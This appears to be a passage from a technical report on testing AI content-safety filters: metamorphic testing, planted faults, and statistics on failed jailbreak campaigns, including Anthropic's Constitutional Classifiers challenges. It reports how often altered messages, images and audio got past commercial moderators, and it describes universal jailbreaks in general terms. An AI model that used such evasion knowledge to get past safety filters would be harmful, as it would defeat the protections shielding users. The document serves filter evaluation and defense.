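The new prompts were also harder, so lack of familiarity may explain only part of the drop. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while most of the new ones present the request as business or research. In one, a person claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's supplier database, which a filter could reasonably allow. Young acknowledges that the choice of styles may have favoured attacks expected to succeed, and that the study cannot prove any filter had seen the public prompts in training. A better test of familiarity would use new prompts that match the public ones in topic, style and openness. If a filter blocked far fewer of those, its score on the public set would overstate its performance even on requests of the same kind.

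## Testing the filter on altered versions of the same request

Measuring a miss rate normally requires a correct label for every test item, and people have to supply or check the labels. Metamorphic testing reduces that work. Testers change a request in a known way and check whether the filter's verdicts on the original and altered requests relate as expected. The rule for how the two verdicts should relate is called a metamorphic relation. With several such rules, testers can turn one labelled request into many tests.

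### Checking relations instead of answers

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed the method for programs whose answers are hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. If it reports a length of 34, a tester cannot easily confirm that no shorter path exists. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest path back must have the same length, so if the program reports 31 for it, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

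Chen and colleagues also wanted to learn more from tests that a program passes, which testers usually set aside. In another of their examples, a faulty search program correctly finds the number 25 in a sorted list. When a tester then searches for the numbers on either side of it, 18 and 40, the program finds neither.

To apply the method to a filter, a tester follows three steps:

1. Choose a forbidden request that the filter blocks. This is the seed.
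2. Change the seed in a way that leaves it forbidden.
3. Run the filter on the altered request, and count a violation if it gets through.

Suppose the seed request is "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" Someone who asks what to feed the dog to kill it wants the same thing, so the filter should block that request too. A filter that only checks for the word "poison" would let it through.

However, a filter that blocked every request about dogs would pass this test, so testers also need the reverse relation, in which a change that makes a request harmless should lift the block. For example, the filter should allow a question about how to stop the neighbour's dog from eating poison. Because the first relation finds misses and the reverse finds false blocks, a suite that uses only one of them favours filters that make the other error.

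Testers can check consistency on requests that nobody has labelled. Suppose they reword 1,000 requests without changing the meaning, and the filter gives the original and reworded versions different verdicts in 60 of the 1,000 pairs. One verdict in each of those 60 pairs must be wrong, so at least 60 of the 2,000 verdicts, or 3%, are errors. The true error rate could be much higher, because the filter may be wrong about both requests in any of the other 940 pairs.

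A change of verdict can also be an improvement. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measures how often filters change their verdicts when software adds retrieved documents to the text, and separates changes that make a right verdict wrong from changes that correct a wrong one. A filter that rarely changes its verdict may be right or wrong each time, so testers need labels showing the correct verdicts to tell which.

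### Tests of commercial filters

In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) used the first kind of relation to test commercial moderation services from Google, Baidu and Huawei. They collected 2,000 English and Chinese text messages. Annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic, meaning abuse, pornography or malicious advertising, and found that the writers of 121 had deliberately altered them to get past moderation. From these, the team derived eleven relations that change characters, words or the surrounding text. The most effective alteration for each service got 83.9% of altered messages past Google's filter, 82.5% past Huawei's and just over half past Baidu's.

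The share of altered abusive messages that got past Google's filter ranged from 19.4% to 83.9%, depending on the type of alteration, and averaged 56% across the types in the published table. The table leaves out one of the eleven types because no service failed on it.

The same approach works for other media. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested filters on toxic text inside images, using a method called OASIS. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on speech, using a method called MTAM. The audio study started from 100 toxic recordings for each service and type of content, and averaged the results for each service.

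| Method | Material behind the relations | Relations | Commercial services | Share of altered items that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTTM | 121 altered messages among 2,000 | 11 | 3 | 0% to 83.9%, by alteration |
| OASIS | 240 altered images among 5,000 | 21 | 5 | 0% to 100%, by alteration |
| MTAM | 1,603 verified clips among 2,000 | 14 | 5 | 0% to 100%, by alteration; 16.7% to 51.1%, average by service |

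The 2023 figures are dated because they come from versions of the image filters released between March 2022 and February 2023, which their makers have had more than three years to change. But *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) still found the weakness in leading safety classifiers, which often changed their verdicts on paraphrases with the same meaning.

More recent tests have focused on language models' own refusals. Moshood and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Xing and colleagues, *Safety Evaluation for Large Language Models with Metamorphic Testing*, which defines seven relations for checking whether a model's safety behaviour stays consistent. In their own study of developers' safety claims, Moshood and colleagues altered benchmark prompts in seven ways. They tested two language models, so the results are not failure rates for any filter. But they checked the altered requests more thoroughly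 than earlier studies did, and the checks greatly changed the result.

### When the alteration removes the harm

An altered request that is no longer forbidden should get through, so counting it as a violation is a mistake. The three tests of commercial services included a check against this, in which people rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that altered items were toxic. The averages were 4.51 for text, 4.46 for images and 4.91 for audio. But an average can hide many invalid items. If 12% of the ratings were 1 and the rest were 5, the average would still be about 4.51. The check on images covered only ten images for each alteration.

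A more serious problem is that these ratings describe all the altered items, while the error rate depends on the ones that got through. If the filter works, those will include a much higher share of items that the alteration made harmless. In a sample of 150 altered prompts, Moshood and colleagues found that 89.3% kept the harmful intent of the original. Among the 312 that seemed to have turned a refusal into compliance, only 28.2% clearly did, 51.0% clearly did not, and the annotators could not settle the rest.

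The two models had refused the originals of 3,417 altered prompts, counting each model separately. Of these, 312 (9.1%) were apparent violations, and the researchers confirmed 19 (0.6% of the total). The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers did not review cases that the automatic graders had passed.

A filter's tester can make the same correction. Suppose the tester applies 8 relations to 200 seeds, which gives 1,600 altered requests, and the filter lets 120 through, an apparent violation rate of 7.5%. People then read all 120 and find that only 36 are still forbidden. They also read a random sample of the 1,600 and estimate that 1,440 of the altered requests, or 90%, are still forbidden.

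| | Still forbidden | No longer forbidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Blocked | 1,404 | 76 | 1,480 |
| Total | 1,440 | 160 | 1,600 |

The corrected violation rate is 36/1,440, or 2.5%. Assuming that 90% of the 120 were also valid would give 108/1,440, or 7.5% again, so the general validity rate alone doesn't correct the result.

A modest sample is enough to estimate the denominator. If the 90% came from 135 valid requests in a sample of 150, the true share could plausibly be between 84% and 94%, and the corrected rate would stay between 2.4% and 2.7%. Errors in judging the 120 requests that got through matter more. If readers wrongly rejected 12 of them, the rate should be 3.3%.

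The table also gives a rough measure of false blocks. About 160 altered requests became harmless by accident, and the filter still blocked about 76 of them. Testers who write harmless versions on purpose will get a better measurement, because they can choose changes that clearly remove the harm.

### Violations that share a seed

The 36 violations are not independent, because if the filter only just recognised a seed as forbidden, several alterations of it may push its score below the threshold. Moshood and colleagues traced their 19 confirmed cases to 11 of 167 pairings of a model with a prompt it had refused, so 6.6% of the pairings had at least one failure. If the 36 violations in the example came from 12 seeds, 6% of the seeds would have at least one violation.

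Shared seeds also weaken the evidence from a test in which no request gets through. If none of the 1,440 valid requests had got through, treating them as independent would put the violation rate at 0.2% or less. Counting each of the 200 seeds as one test would instead show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1.5% of the requests the filter blocks would get through under at least one of the eight alterations. This limit holds only if the tester drew the seeds at random from the requests that the filter blocks.

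Violations from different seeds can also share a cause. If 30 of the 36 came from one alteration, the developer probably has one fault to repair, such as a step that fails to standardise text before the classifier reads it. Adding seeds would measure that fault more precisely but would not show how the filter handles a ninth alteration. Readers can see both patterns when results are broken down by seed and by relation, but not from a single rate.

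### Misses that never become seeds

The procedure starts from requests that the filter blocks, so it leaves out every request that the filter misses before any alteration. If a filter misses all forbidden requests in some language, none of them becomes a seed, and the violation rate can still be zero.

In MTTM, Google's filter caught 1,306 of 1,633 abusive messages before any alteration, but only 168 of 537 pornographic ones. The test excluded the 369 pornographic messages (69%) that the filter missed. Altered versions of the remaining messages got past the filter an average of 56% of the time for abuse and 27% for pornography.

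Wang and colleagues concluded that the filter performed much better on pornography, but counting the dropped messages reverses the comparison. If a message that gets through unaltered also gets through when altered, the filter would block about 35% of altered abusive messages and 23% of altered pornographic ones. Some of the 369 messages may have been acceptable under Google's own policy, since their labels came from a public dataset. Even so, the published violation rates don't show which kind of content the filter handles better.

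The simplest remedy is to publish the miss rate on the unaltered requests next to the violation rate. Testers can also start from permitted requests and change them into forbidden ones. The filter should let the first version through and block the second. This test does not require the filter to have already caught a forbidden request, so it can cover kinds of content that the filter misses entirely.

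### Why the violation rate is not the miss rate in use

Wang and colleagues found that the five image filters that failed on every item under some alterations also caught an average of 97.8% of 150 ordinary harmful images. Both results can be right because they describe different inputs. The miss rate in use depends on how often people send each kind of input, which a test that applies every alteration equally often doesn't measure.

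The 240 altered images from social media give a rough idea of how much a filter's miss rate depends on which alterations are common. One alteration appeared in 46.3% of them, and Google's filter missed only 6% of the abusive test images altered that way. Several others appeared in a single image each, and some of these defeated the filter nearly every time. The filter missed 56% of the abusive test images when all 21 alterations counted equally, but 35% when each was weighted by how often it appeared in the 240 images.

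Even the 35% figure applies only to altered content. Writers had altered 121 (8%) of the 1,476 toxic text messages that the MTTM team collected. The weights are also uncertain. Social media companies had presumably removed some harmful posts before the researchers collected their data, so alterations that evaded removal may be overrepresented. Users may also switch to other alterations when a filter improves.

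An opponent who wants to get one particular item through can pick whichever alteration works best and has no reason to use them in these proportions. For him, the highest rate in the table matters more than either average. Even if that rate is low, the filter has been tested only against a fixed list of alterations, and an opponent can try others.

### Which relations are enough

Testers chose 7 to 21 relations in these studies, and it is hard to say whether that is enough. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, argue that nobody can list every property that a correct program must have, so a set of relations can only be adequate relative to some chosen standard. Theirs builds on an ordinary coverage criterion, which supplies a list of requirements, such as running each statement of a program. For each requirement, at least one seed that meets it must go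 through at least k different relations. The degree of adequacy is the average over all requirements of

min(1, m/k)

where m is the largest number of relations that the testers applied to any one seed meeting the requirement.

Someone testing a filter could use the policy's topics as the requirements. Suppose there are ten topics and k is 4. Six topics have a seed that went through four or more relations, two have a seed that went through two, one has a seed that went through one, and one has no seed. The adequacy is (6 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/10, or 72.5%. The topic without a seed deserves attention first, particularly if it has none because the filter missed every request the testers tried.

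Fu and colleagues also want the k relations to differ in the relationship they require between outputs. By that standard, the relations in MTTM are all alike, since each requires the verdict to stay the same. A twelfth alteration of this kind would widen the range of inputs without checking a new property. The reverse relation would check a new property, and so would a relation between scores, for example that a request should not score lower after someone makes its harmful purpose more explicit.

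For conventional programs, testers can derive relations systematically from the specification. Fu and colleagues derived 142 relations for a 107-line program that calculates phone bills, and 25,168 for a program of about 10,000 lines that searches text for patterns. Testers of a filter have only a written policy to work from, and it is unlikely to specify which changes of wording matter. The studies of commercial filters therefore based their relations on what users do.

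The Good-Turing estimate can show how complete a list of alterations is. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. In the OASIS study, seven of the 21 alterations each appeared in only one of the 240 images. If the images were a random sample, the chance that the next altered image would show an alteration missing from the list was about 7/240, or 3%. The list was fairly complete for users of those platforms at that time, but the estimate does not cover new alterations that people invent after the filter learns the old ones.

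Developers can weaken the evidence from a set of alterations by training the filter on them. Wang and colleagues retrained an abuse classifier on 300 altered messages that it had missed. Before retraining, the classifier missed between 12.0% and 81.4% of altered messages, depending on the alteration. Afterwards it missed at most 5.9%, and its accuracy on the original test set barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%. The second test used the same kinds of alterations as the training data, so the low rate shows only that the classifier learned those alterations. Testing it on kinds left out of the training would show whether the improvement carries over.

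Retraining can also reduce misses while increasing false blocks. The audio team retrained a classifier and tested it on altered recordings, some toxic and some harmless. The percentages in MTAM imply that misses fell from about 354 to 40 on 600 toxic recordings, while false blocks rose from 4 to 12 on 300 harmless ones. A developer might well accept that exchange, but a test suite containing only toxic recordings would not have revealed the increase in false blocks.

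None of these standards directly measures whether the relations would expose a fault. Fu and colleagues checked theirs by planting faults in seven conventional programs and found that test suites with higher adequacy usually caught more of them. Showing the same for a filter would require planting faults in it.

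## Testing the tests by planting faults in the filter

When a filter passes a set of tests, either the filter is good or the tests are too weak to find its faults. One way to tell is to break a copy of the filter on purpose and run the same tests on it. If the broken copy also passes, a pass by the real filter is no evidence that it is free of that fault. Software engineers call this mutation testing and each broken copy a mutant.

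### Small faults in ordinary code

The idea dates from the 1970s. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. A tester can therefore plant many simple errors, one per copy of the program, and count how many copies the tests detect. Software usually makes the copies by fixed rules, such as replacing an operator or deleting a statement. The result is the mutation score:

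mutation score = mutants detected / (mutants planted − equivalent mutants)

Suppose the software around a filter blocks a request if its score is at least 0.5. A tester makes three mutants: one blocks only requests that score above 0.5, one blocks those that score at least 0.6, and one reverses the rule and blocks those that score 0.5 or less. A test request that scores 0.9 detects only the reversed rule, so the mutation score, the share of mutants detected, is 1/3. Adding a request that scores 0.5 raises it to 3/3, because the other two mutants let that request through.

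An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original on every input, so no test can detect it. For example, if scores come in steps of 0.01, moving the threshold from 0.495 to 0.5 changes no verdict. Testers have to find equivalent mutants by hand, because no algorithm can identify all of them. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) proves that, for most programming languages, no method can always generate adequate tests automatically, because such a method could also determine which mutants are equivalent.

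Budd and colleagues also set out the method's two assumptions. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. Suppose a program passes its tests, and those tests can distinguish it from every close program that behaves differently. If the hypothesis is true, the program is correct, because any correct program close to it would pass the same tests and so must behave identically. Nobody can try every close program, so testers also rely on the second assumption, the coupling effect, which is that tests that detect the small mutants also detect larger faults.

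Budd and colleagues proved that the coupling effect holds for decision tables, a simple kind of program that lists rules combining yes-or-no conditions and gives the actions to take. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules has over a million possible inputs, but it takes at most 400 tests to detect every mutant and rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions. The proof assumes that no two rules lead to the same actions.

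A safety filter breaks this assumption because many different rules all lead to "block". Budd and colleagues show what can then go wrong, using two tables. One acts when conditions 1 and 3 match each other, and the other acts when conditions 2 and 4 match each other. Eight tests detect every mutant of the first table, yet the two tables give the same answers on all eight tests and opposite answers on the other eight possible inputs.

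The competent programmer hypothesis is also doubtful for a classifier, because nobody writes its weights and there is no reason to expect a newly trained classifier to be nearly correct. The hypothesis is more plausible for the surrounding software and for a small update to a filter that already works.

### Whether planted faults predict real ones

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, the study used the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it. If mutants are good substitutes for real faults, the extra test should also detect at least one mutant that the other tests miss. This happened for 73% of the faults. Just and colleagues judged that better rules for making mutants would cover another 10%. They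 found no suitable rule for the remaining 17%, most of which were wrong algorithms or code that should not have been there.

The link was weaker than the 73% suggests. Some of the extra tests ran code that no other test had reached, so they would have detected new mutants anyway. The extra tests that reached no new code detected only two new mutants on average, and 40% of them detected none. Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found that suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real fault. This held even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both of the suites being compared had run.

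Papadakis, Shin and colleagues objected in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018) that test suite size could explain most of this link, as Inozemtseva and Holmes had found for code coverage. In their data from Java and C programs, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, they fell to about 0.05 to 0.20.

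High scores were still useful. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with random suites of the same size. For 60% of the Java faults and 87% of the C faults, the high-scoring suites were significantly more likely to detect the fault. The chance of detecting those faults rose by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. Most real faults had at least one mutant that behaved very much like them, but only about 1% of all mutants behaved much like the fault under study, and the rest add noise to the score.

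Chen and colleagues, including Just, reject comparisons of random suites of equal size, as they do for code coverage. Both sides' results suggest that killing more mutants can improve a test suite, but neither side's results show that a suite with a mutation score of 80% will find 80% of real faults. An undetected mutant is easier to interpret than the score because it is a specific fault that the tests miss.

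### Faults in a trained classifier

Changing the code, like measuring its coverage, reveals little about a trained classifier. *DeepMutation* (2018) adapted the method to neural networks. It plants faults in the training data or the training program and trains a new network, or it alters a finished network directly. Direct changes take less computation, but a randomly altered weight may not resemble any mistake a developer would make. *DeepCrime* (2021) instead bases its planted faults on mistakes people have made in real deep-learning projects.

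Training is partly random, so two classifiers trained on the same data can classify some texts differently. A changed classification therefore may not be caused by the planted fault. To account for this, *DeepCrime* trains several copies with the fault and several without it. It counts a mutant as detected only if the two groups' test scores differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose five ordinary copies of a filter catch between 494 and 498 of 500 forbidden prompts, and five copies trained without one topic catch between 461 and 472. If leaving out the topic made no difference, the chance of all five altered copies scoring below all five ordinary ones would be 1 in 252. With three copies of each kind it would be 1 in 20, and with one of each it would be 1 in 2. Testing faults planted in the surrounding software doesn't require multiple copies, because the classifier stays the same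 and any changed verdict comes from the planted fault.

A planted fault can change a filter's test results without stopping its release. In ordinary software, one failed test is often enough to stop a release, but a filter's developers usually tolerate some misses. Comparing a mutant with ordinary copies of the filter also assumes that those copies are sound, which the developer of a new filter does not know. For a release decision, it is more useful to count a mutant as detected only if the release rule rejects it.

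### Planted faults as a test of automated judges

Researchers have also planted faults in documents to test the language models that review them. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) took diagrams of the main concepts in a software system, each paired with a written description of that system. They made 547 faulty versions, for example by removing a concept, reversing a relationship or adding something irrelevant. Three language models, each with two prompts, then listed the problems they found in each diagram.

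The judges found 82.4% of the planted faults overall. They found 97.8% of attributes that belonged to an unrelated subject, but only 62.3% of missing attributes. Planting mostly obvious faults would therefore make a judge look better than it is.

Delcourt and colleagues also had people check the judges' complaints about ten unaltered diagrams. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5-mini found almost the same share of planted faults, 87.1% and 86.6%, but 63.7% of GPT-5.3-Codex's complaints were valid, compared with 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's. A judge that lists many possible problems is more likely to mention the planted one by chance. Across the six combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the share of planted faults found and the share of valid complaints was 0.62, and 11 of the 15 pairs of combinations ranked in the same order on both measures. With only six combinations, that is weak evidence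 that planted-fault tests can replace human checks.

The same problem would affect the tests of a filter, since a release rule that rejects every filter has a perfect mutation score. Sion and April saw something similar when they planted 46 faults in three small web services. Tests written by an independent AI verifier detected 95.4% of the faults, but taken at face value they also rejected a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. That fell to 8 runs after the researchers corrected their test software, which had run some tests without the inputs they needed. Testers should therefore run the unaltered system alongside the mutants and investigate any test it fails.

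### Faults to plant in a filter

None of these studies planted faults in a safety filter, so it is an inference that the method would work on one. The small code changes that standard tools make are a poor starting point. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, designed 292 mutants that break properties a scientific program should have, such as conservation of a quantity. Only 5.14% matched any of 1,250 mutants from a standard tool, and three of the five kinds of fault never appeared in the tool's output. Li and colleagues argue that the coupling effect may not extend from code edits to such faults. The lack of overlap doesn't prove this, since the same tests might detect both, but it is a good reason to plant the important faults directly.

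For a filter, a developer could start with these seven:

| Planted fault | How it could happen by accident | Needs retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One topic missing from training | A data file fails to load | Yes |
| Threshold raised | Someone enters 0.6 instead of 0.5 | No |
| Long inputs cut short | The classifier receives only the start of a text | No |
| One language bypassed | The software sends that language to a disabled classifier | No |
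| One channel bypassed | Nobody connects the filter to a new upload feature | No |
| Silent timeout | The software lets a request through if the classifier is slow | No |
| Everything blocked | Someone enters a threshold of 0 | No |

### A test suite that overlooks a failed language

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 500 forbidden prompts and releases it if it catches at least 490 of them (98%). The prompts cover ten topics, with 50 each. Five are in one particular language and six are very long. The developer types in all the prompts and runs them one at a time. The unaltered filter catches 497, including all five in that language and all six long ones.

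The invented results below compare the 98% pass mark with a stricter release rule that also requires the filter to catch at least 80% of the prompts in each topic, language and length group.

| Planted fault | Caught, of 500 | 98% pass mark | With group minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 497 | Passes | Passes |
| One topic missing from training | 467 | Detected | Detected |
| Threshold raised | 488 | Detected | Detected |
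| Long inputs cut short | 493 | Not detected | Detected |
| One language bypassed | 492 | Not detected | Detected |
| Uploaded documents bypassed | 497 | Not detected | Not detected |
| Silent timeout under heavy load | 497 | Not detected | Not detected |
| Everything blocked | 500 | Not detected | Not detected |

When the filter no longer checks one language, it still catches 492 prompts, or 98.4%, and passes. The group minimum detects the fault because the filter catches none of the five prompts in that language. Adding the group minimum raises the mutation score from 2/7 to 4/7.

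These prompts can't reveal the last three faults at any pass mark. A bypass for uploaded documents doesn't affect typed prompts, so testers need to send some of the prompts as documents and apply the group minimum to each channel. The timeout appears only if testers slow the classifier down or send many requests at once. To detect the filter that blocks everything, they need permitted requests and a limit on false blocks. With all three additions, the mutation score is 7/7.

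The developer could also compare the new version's verdicts with the previous version's, prompt by prompt. This would show five new misses, all in one language, even if nobody had grouped the results by language. Comparing only the totals is much less informative. If two equally good filters made 11 misses between them on separate samples of 500, there would be an 11% chance that the newer one made at least 8 of them. But prompt-by-prompt comparison finds only what an update has broken, so it would show no new misses if the filter had never worked in that language.

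### Planting a smaller fault

A test suite that detects a filter's complete failure in one language may not detect a partial failure. With five prompts and a minimum of 80%, the release rule rejects a filter only if the filter misses at least two prompts. The rule has an 81% chance of detecting a fault that makes the filter miss half of the forbidden requests in that language, but only a 26% chance if the filter misses a fifth of them.

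Testing 22 prompts in the language and allowing at most one miss would raise that 26% to 95%, and the same rule would certainly detect a complete failure. Under the coupling effect, tests that detect small faults also tend to detect large ones, so testers learn more by planting a fault that is only just serious enough to matter.

A stricter rule also rejects more good filters. Suppose a filter misses only 1% of forbidden requests in each of 20 languages. With 22 prompts per language and at most one miss allowed, the filter has a 34% chance of failing in at least one language. With 40 prompts per language and at most three misses allowed, that chance falls to 1.4%, and the chance of detecting a language with a 20% miss rate is 97%. The larger plan needs 800 prompts, compared with 440 for the smaller one. Planted faults help a developer choose between such plans by showing which faults each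 rule would fail to detect.

### What planting faults costs

Six of the seven faults are in the surrounding software and can be planted without any training. Running 500 prompts on each takes 3,000 verdicts, or five minutes at ten a second. The seventh fault, leaving a topic out of training, takes much more work. To test ten topics, the developer would have to train five copies of the classifier without each topic, plus five ordinary copies for comparison, for a total of 55. Testing only the three topics where misses would do the most harm reduces the total to 20.

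The developer can quickly check the release rule without running a mutant, by changing the recorded verdicts for one language to misses and applying the rule again. This shows whether the rule would reject a filter that failed in that language. The same method works for a topic, but it assumes that the classifier would miss every request on that topic, whereas a real classifier might recognise some from what it learned about other topics. Changing the verdicts also doesn't check the test software. Running a real mutant might reveal, for example, that the testers' "uploaded" prompts actually reach the filter as typed text.

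People must also examine the mutants that the tests fail to detect, because some may be harmless. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult cases from their trial runs and judged that the change had clearly made the diagram worse in 69 and had done little damage in the other 10. If a developer removes a rule for one language and a second classifier still catches every test case the rule caught, the mutant may be equivalent to the original filter, or it may have lost protection that the tests are too few to show.

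### Faults that nobody thought to plant

A developer who never considered uploaded documents will not write tests for them or plant a fault that affects them. The mutation score can then be perfect even though the filter ignores every upload. Testing more prompts would not help. No confidence bound applies to the score either, because the planted faults are not a random sample of the faults in real filters.

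It isn't clear whether planted faults are usually easier or harder to detect than real ones. Andrews (2005) found that mutants made by fixed rules resembled real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Just and colleagues note that only one of the eight programs in that study contained real faults. Some of the faults proposed above, such as the loss of an entire topic, are probably easier to detect than those that filters develop in practice.

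Past failures are a good source of more realistic faults. Just and colleagues recreated each real fault by undoing the developers' repair, and a filter's developer can do the same with every fault that users or testers have reported. Restoring an old fault shows whether the current tests would catch its return. Using past failures makes the list of faults less dependent on imagination, but it adds only failures that somebody noticed.

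A developer can also ask someone who did not write the tests to choose the faults. The experiment by Sion and April gives some indirect support for this. The AI agent that wrote each program handled several subtle interactions correctly but did not test them. Its tests detected 85.1% of the planted faults, compared with 95.4% for the same model working as a verifier in a fresh context. The agent's tests had detected about 95% of small automatic changes to the code, so a high score on routine mutants was little indication of the gaps. A verifier from another company also detected 85.1%, so using a different model did not help in itself.

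## What an unsuccessful attack campaign shows

Planting faults in a filter tests only for weaknesses that somebody has thought of. To look for others, developers pay people to attack the filter or build software that attacks it, and they often report that no attack succeeded. Such a report is direct evidence that someone who deliberately looks for an input the filter misses will not find one. The evidence is stronger if the attackers made many separate attempts, and if the same attempts would have broken a worse filter.

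### Counting campaigns instead of prompts

A campaign is one complete attempt to defeat a filter, by a person, a team or an automated system. Someone who sends 100 prompts in a campaign reads each reply before writing the next prompt, so the prompts are not independent samples from a fixed mix. Kaur therefore counts each campaign as one trial. Counting each prompt as a trial multiplies the apparent sample size by the number of prompts per campaign. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misapply the arithmetic in their own favour.

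Suppose five people each send 100 prompts and none of them succeeds. The developer wants to know whether the next attacker will succeed, so the relevant sample is the five attackers. With no successes among five, the 95% upper confidence bound on a similar attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. If the 500 prompts were independent tests, the bound on each prompt's chance of success would be 0.6%.

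| Failed campaigns | Upper confidence bound on the next one's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The campaigns must also be independent. For Kaur, this means starting each one with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over from earlier campaigns. Five colleagues who share their notes have run something closer to one campaign than five. The sixth campaign must resemble the others in skill and length, since five ten-hour campaigns do not show how much someone could do in 100 hours.

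### Whether the attackers would have broken a worse filter

A failed campaign is weak evidence if the attackers would have failed against almost any filter. Kaur measures this with two rates: q₁ is the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The evidence from n failed campaigns, in bits, is

n × log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

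Suppose attack campaigns succeed 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. This is 3.17 bits of evidence, since each bit halves the odds. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean results from a fixed set of prompts to provide as much evidence, if the unacceptable failure rate were 0.1% and the acceptable rate half that.

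Five such failures give 15.85 bits of evidence and divide the odds by about 59,000. If the same attackers succeed 85% of the time against acceptable systems, five failures give only 2.92 bits and divide the odds by 7.6. Someone who started at even odds would still believe there was a 12% chance that the system is unsafe. A published attack success rate cannot distinguish these two cases, because q₁ is 90% in both.

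Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and the larger figure depends heavily on them. Five failed campaigns can divide the odds by 59,000 and still leave a sixth with up to a 45% chance of success, because the first calculation assumes that 90% of campaigns succeed against an unsafe system. It leaves out systems that fall to 20% of campaigns, which a developer should also regard as unsafe if the feared harm is large. With q₁ at 20% and q₀ at 2%, five failures divide the odds by only 2.8.

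To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a system they already know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such systems but almost never report how often attackers break them. Anthropic has given government testers in the United States and Britain versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, which could serve this purpose.

Anthropic published a comparison of this kind, using fixed prompts. It ran 10,000 computer-generated attacks on the same model with and without its classifiers. The attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time with the classifiers and 86% of the time without them. Since most of the attacks worked on the unprotected model, the lower rate can be attributed to the classifiers. The test did not measure how often a person who adapts to the filter would succeed.

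An unguarded model is also an easy control, because attackers who always break it may still miss a narrow gap in a filter. A harder control would be a copy of the filter with a planted fault that the attackers do not know about, such as a failure to screen one language. If few of them find the fault, their failure to break the real filter is weak evidence that it has no gap of that size.

Testers also need to run enough campaigns against the control. If attackers break it in 9 campaigns out of 10, the lower 95% confidence bound on q₁ is 61%. With q₀ still at 10%, using that bound means that five failed campaigns against the real filter divide the odds by about 62, instead of the 59,000 given by the observed 90%. q₀ is harder to measure because it requires a system known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀, which gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

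### Three tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has tested successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers with human attackers. It reported the first two results below in February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues reported the third in January 2026. All the questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Effort | What counted as a universal jailbreak | Found |
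|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours in two months | Detailed answers to all ten questions | None |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours in a week | Detailed answers to all eight questions | One |
| System of January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours | Answers to all eight questions, with detail comparable to an unguarded model's | None |

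The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the public demonstration used a later version. The results don't establish that the later version was weaker. If each participant counts as one campaign, the failure of all 183 attackers against the prototype puts an upper bound of 1.6% on its success rate. The rate in the public demonstration was 1 in 339, or 0.3%. If the prototype's attackers had faced the same odds, the chance that all 183 would fail was 58%.

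The 183 participants spent about 16 hours each, which may be too little time to find a universal jailbreak. When Cunningham and colleagues later tested a classifier system of the older design, attackers found four universal jailbreaks, which took 27 hours each on average. They found only one for its replacement, and it took 100 hours. Some of the 183 must have worked longer than average, but the failure of mostly short attempts is weak evidence that a filter would stop an attacker who can spend weeks.

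The length of the test mattered in the public demonstration as well. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. A five-day test would have ended without a full success. On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of up to $20,000, which may have drawn more effort.

Even the count of successes depends on how success is defined. Of the four participants who got all eight answers, Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, reports that the other two used several separate jailbreaks. A developer would count one success if worried about a single attack that many people could reuse, but four if worried about a determined person getting all eight answers.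 Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

The number of campaigns also depends on which users are counted. The 339 participants are those who got past at least one question. Anthropic counted 13,960 users in all, and using that total would lower the success rate from 0.3% to 0.007%. Many of those users presumably tried a few prompts and left, so the smaller group is a better guide to serious attackers. But it leaves out any skilled attacker who failed at the first question.

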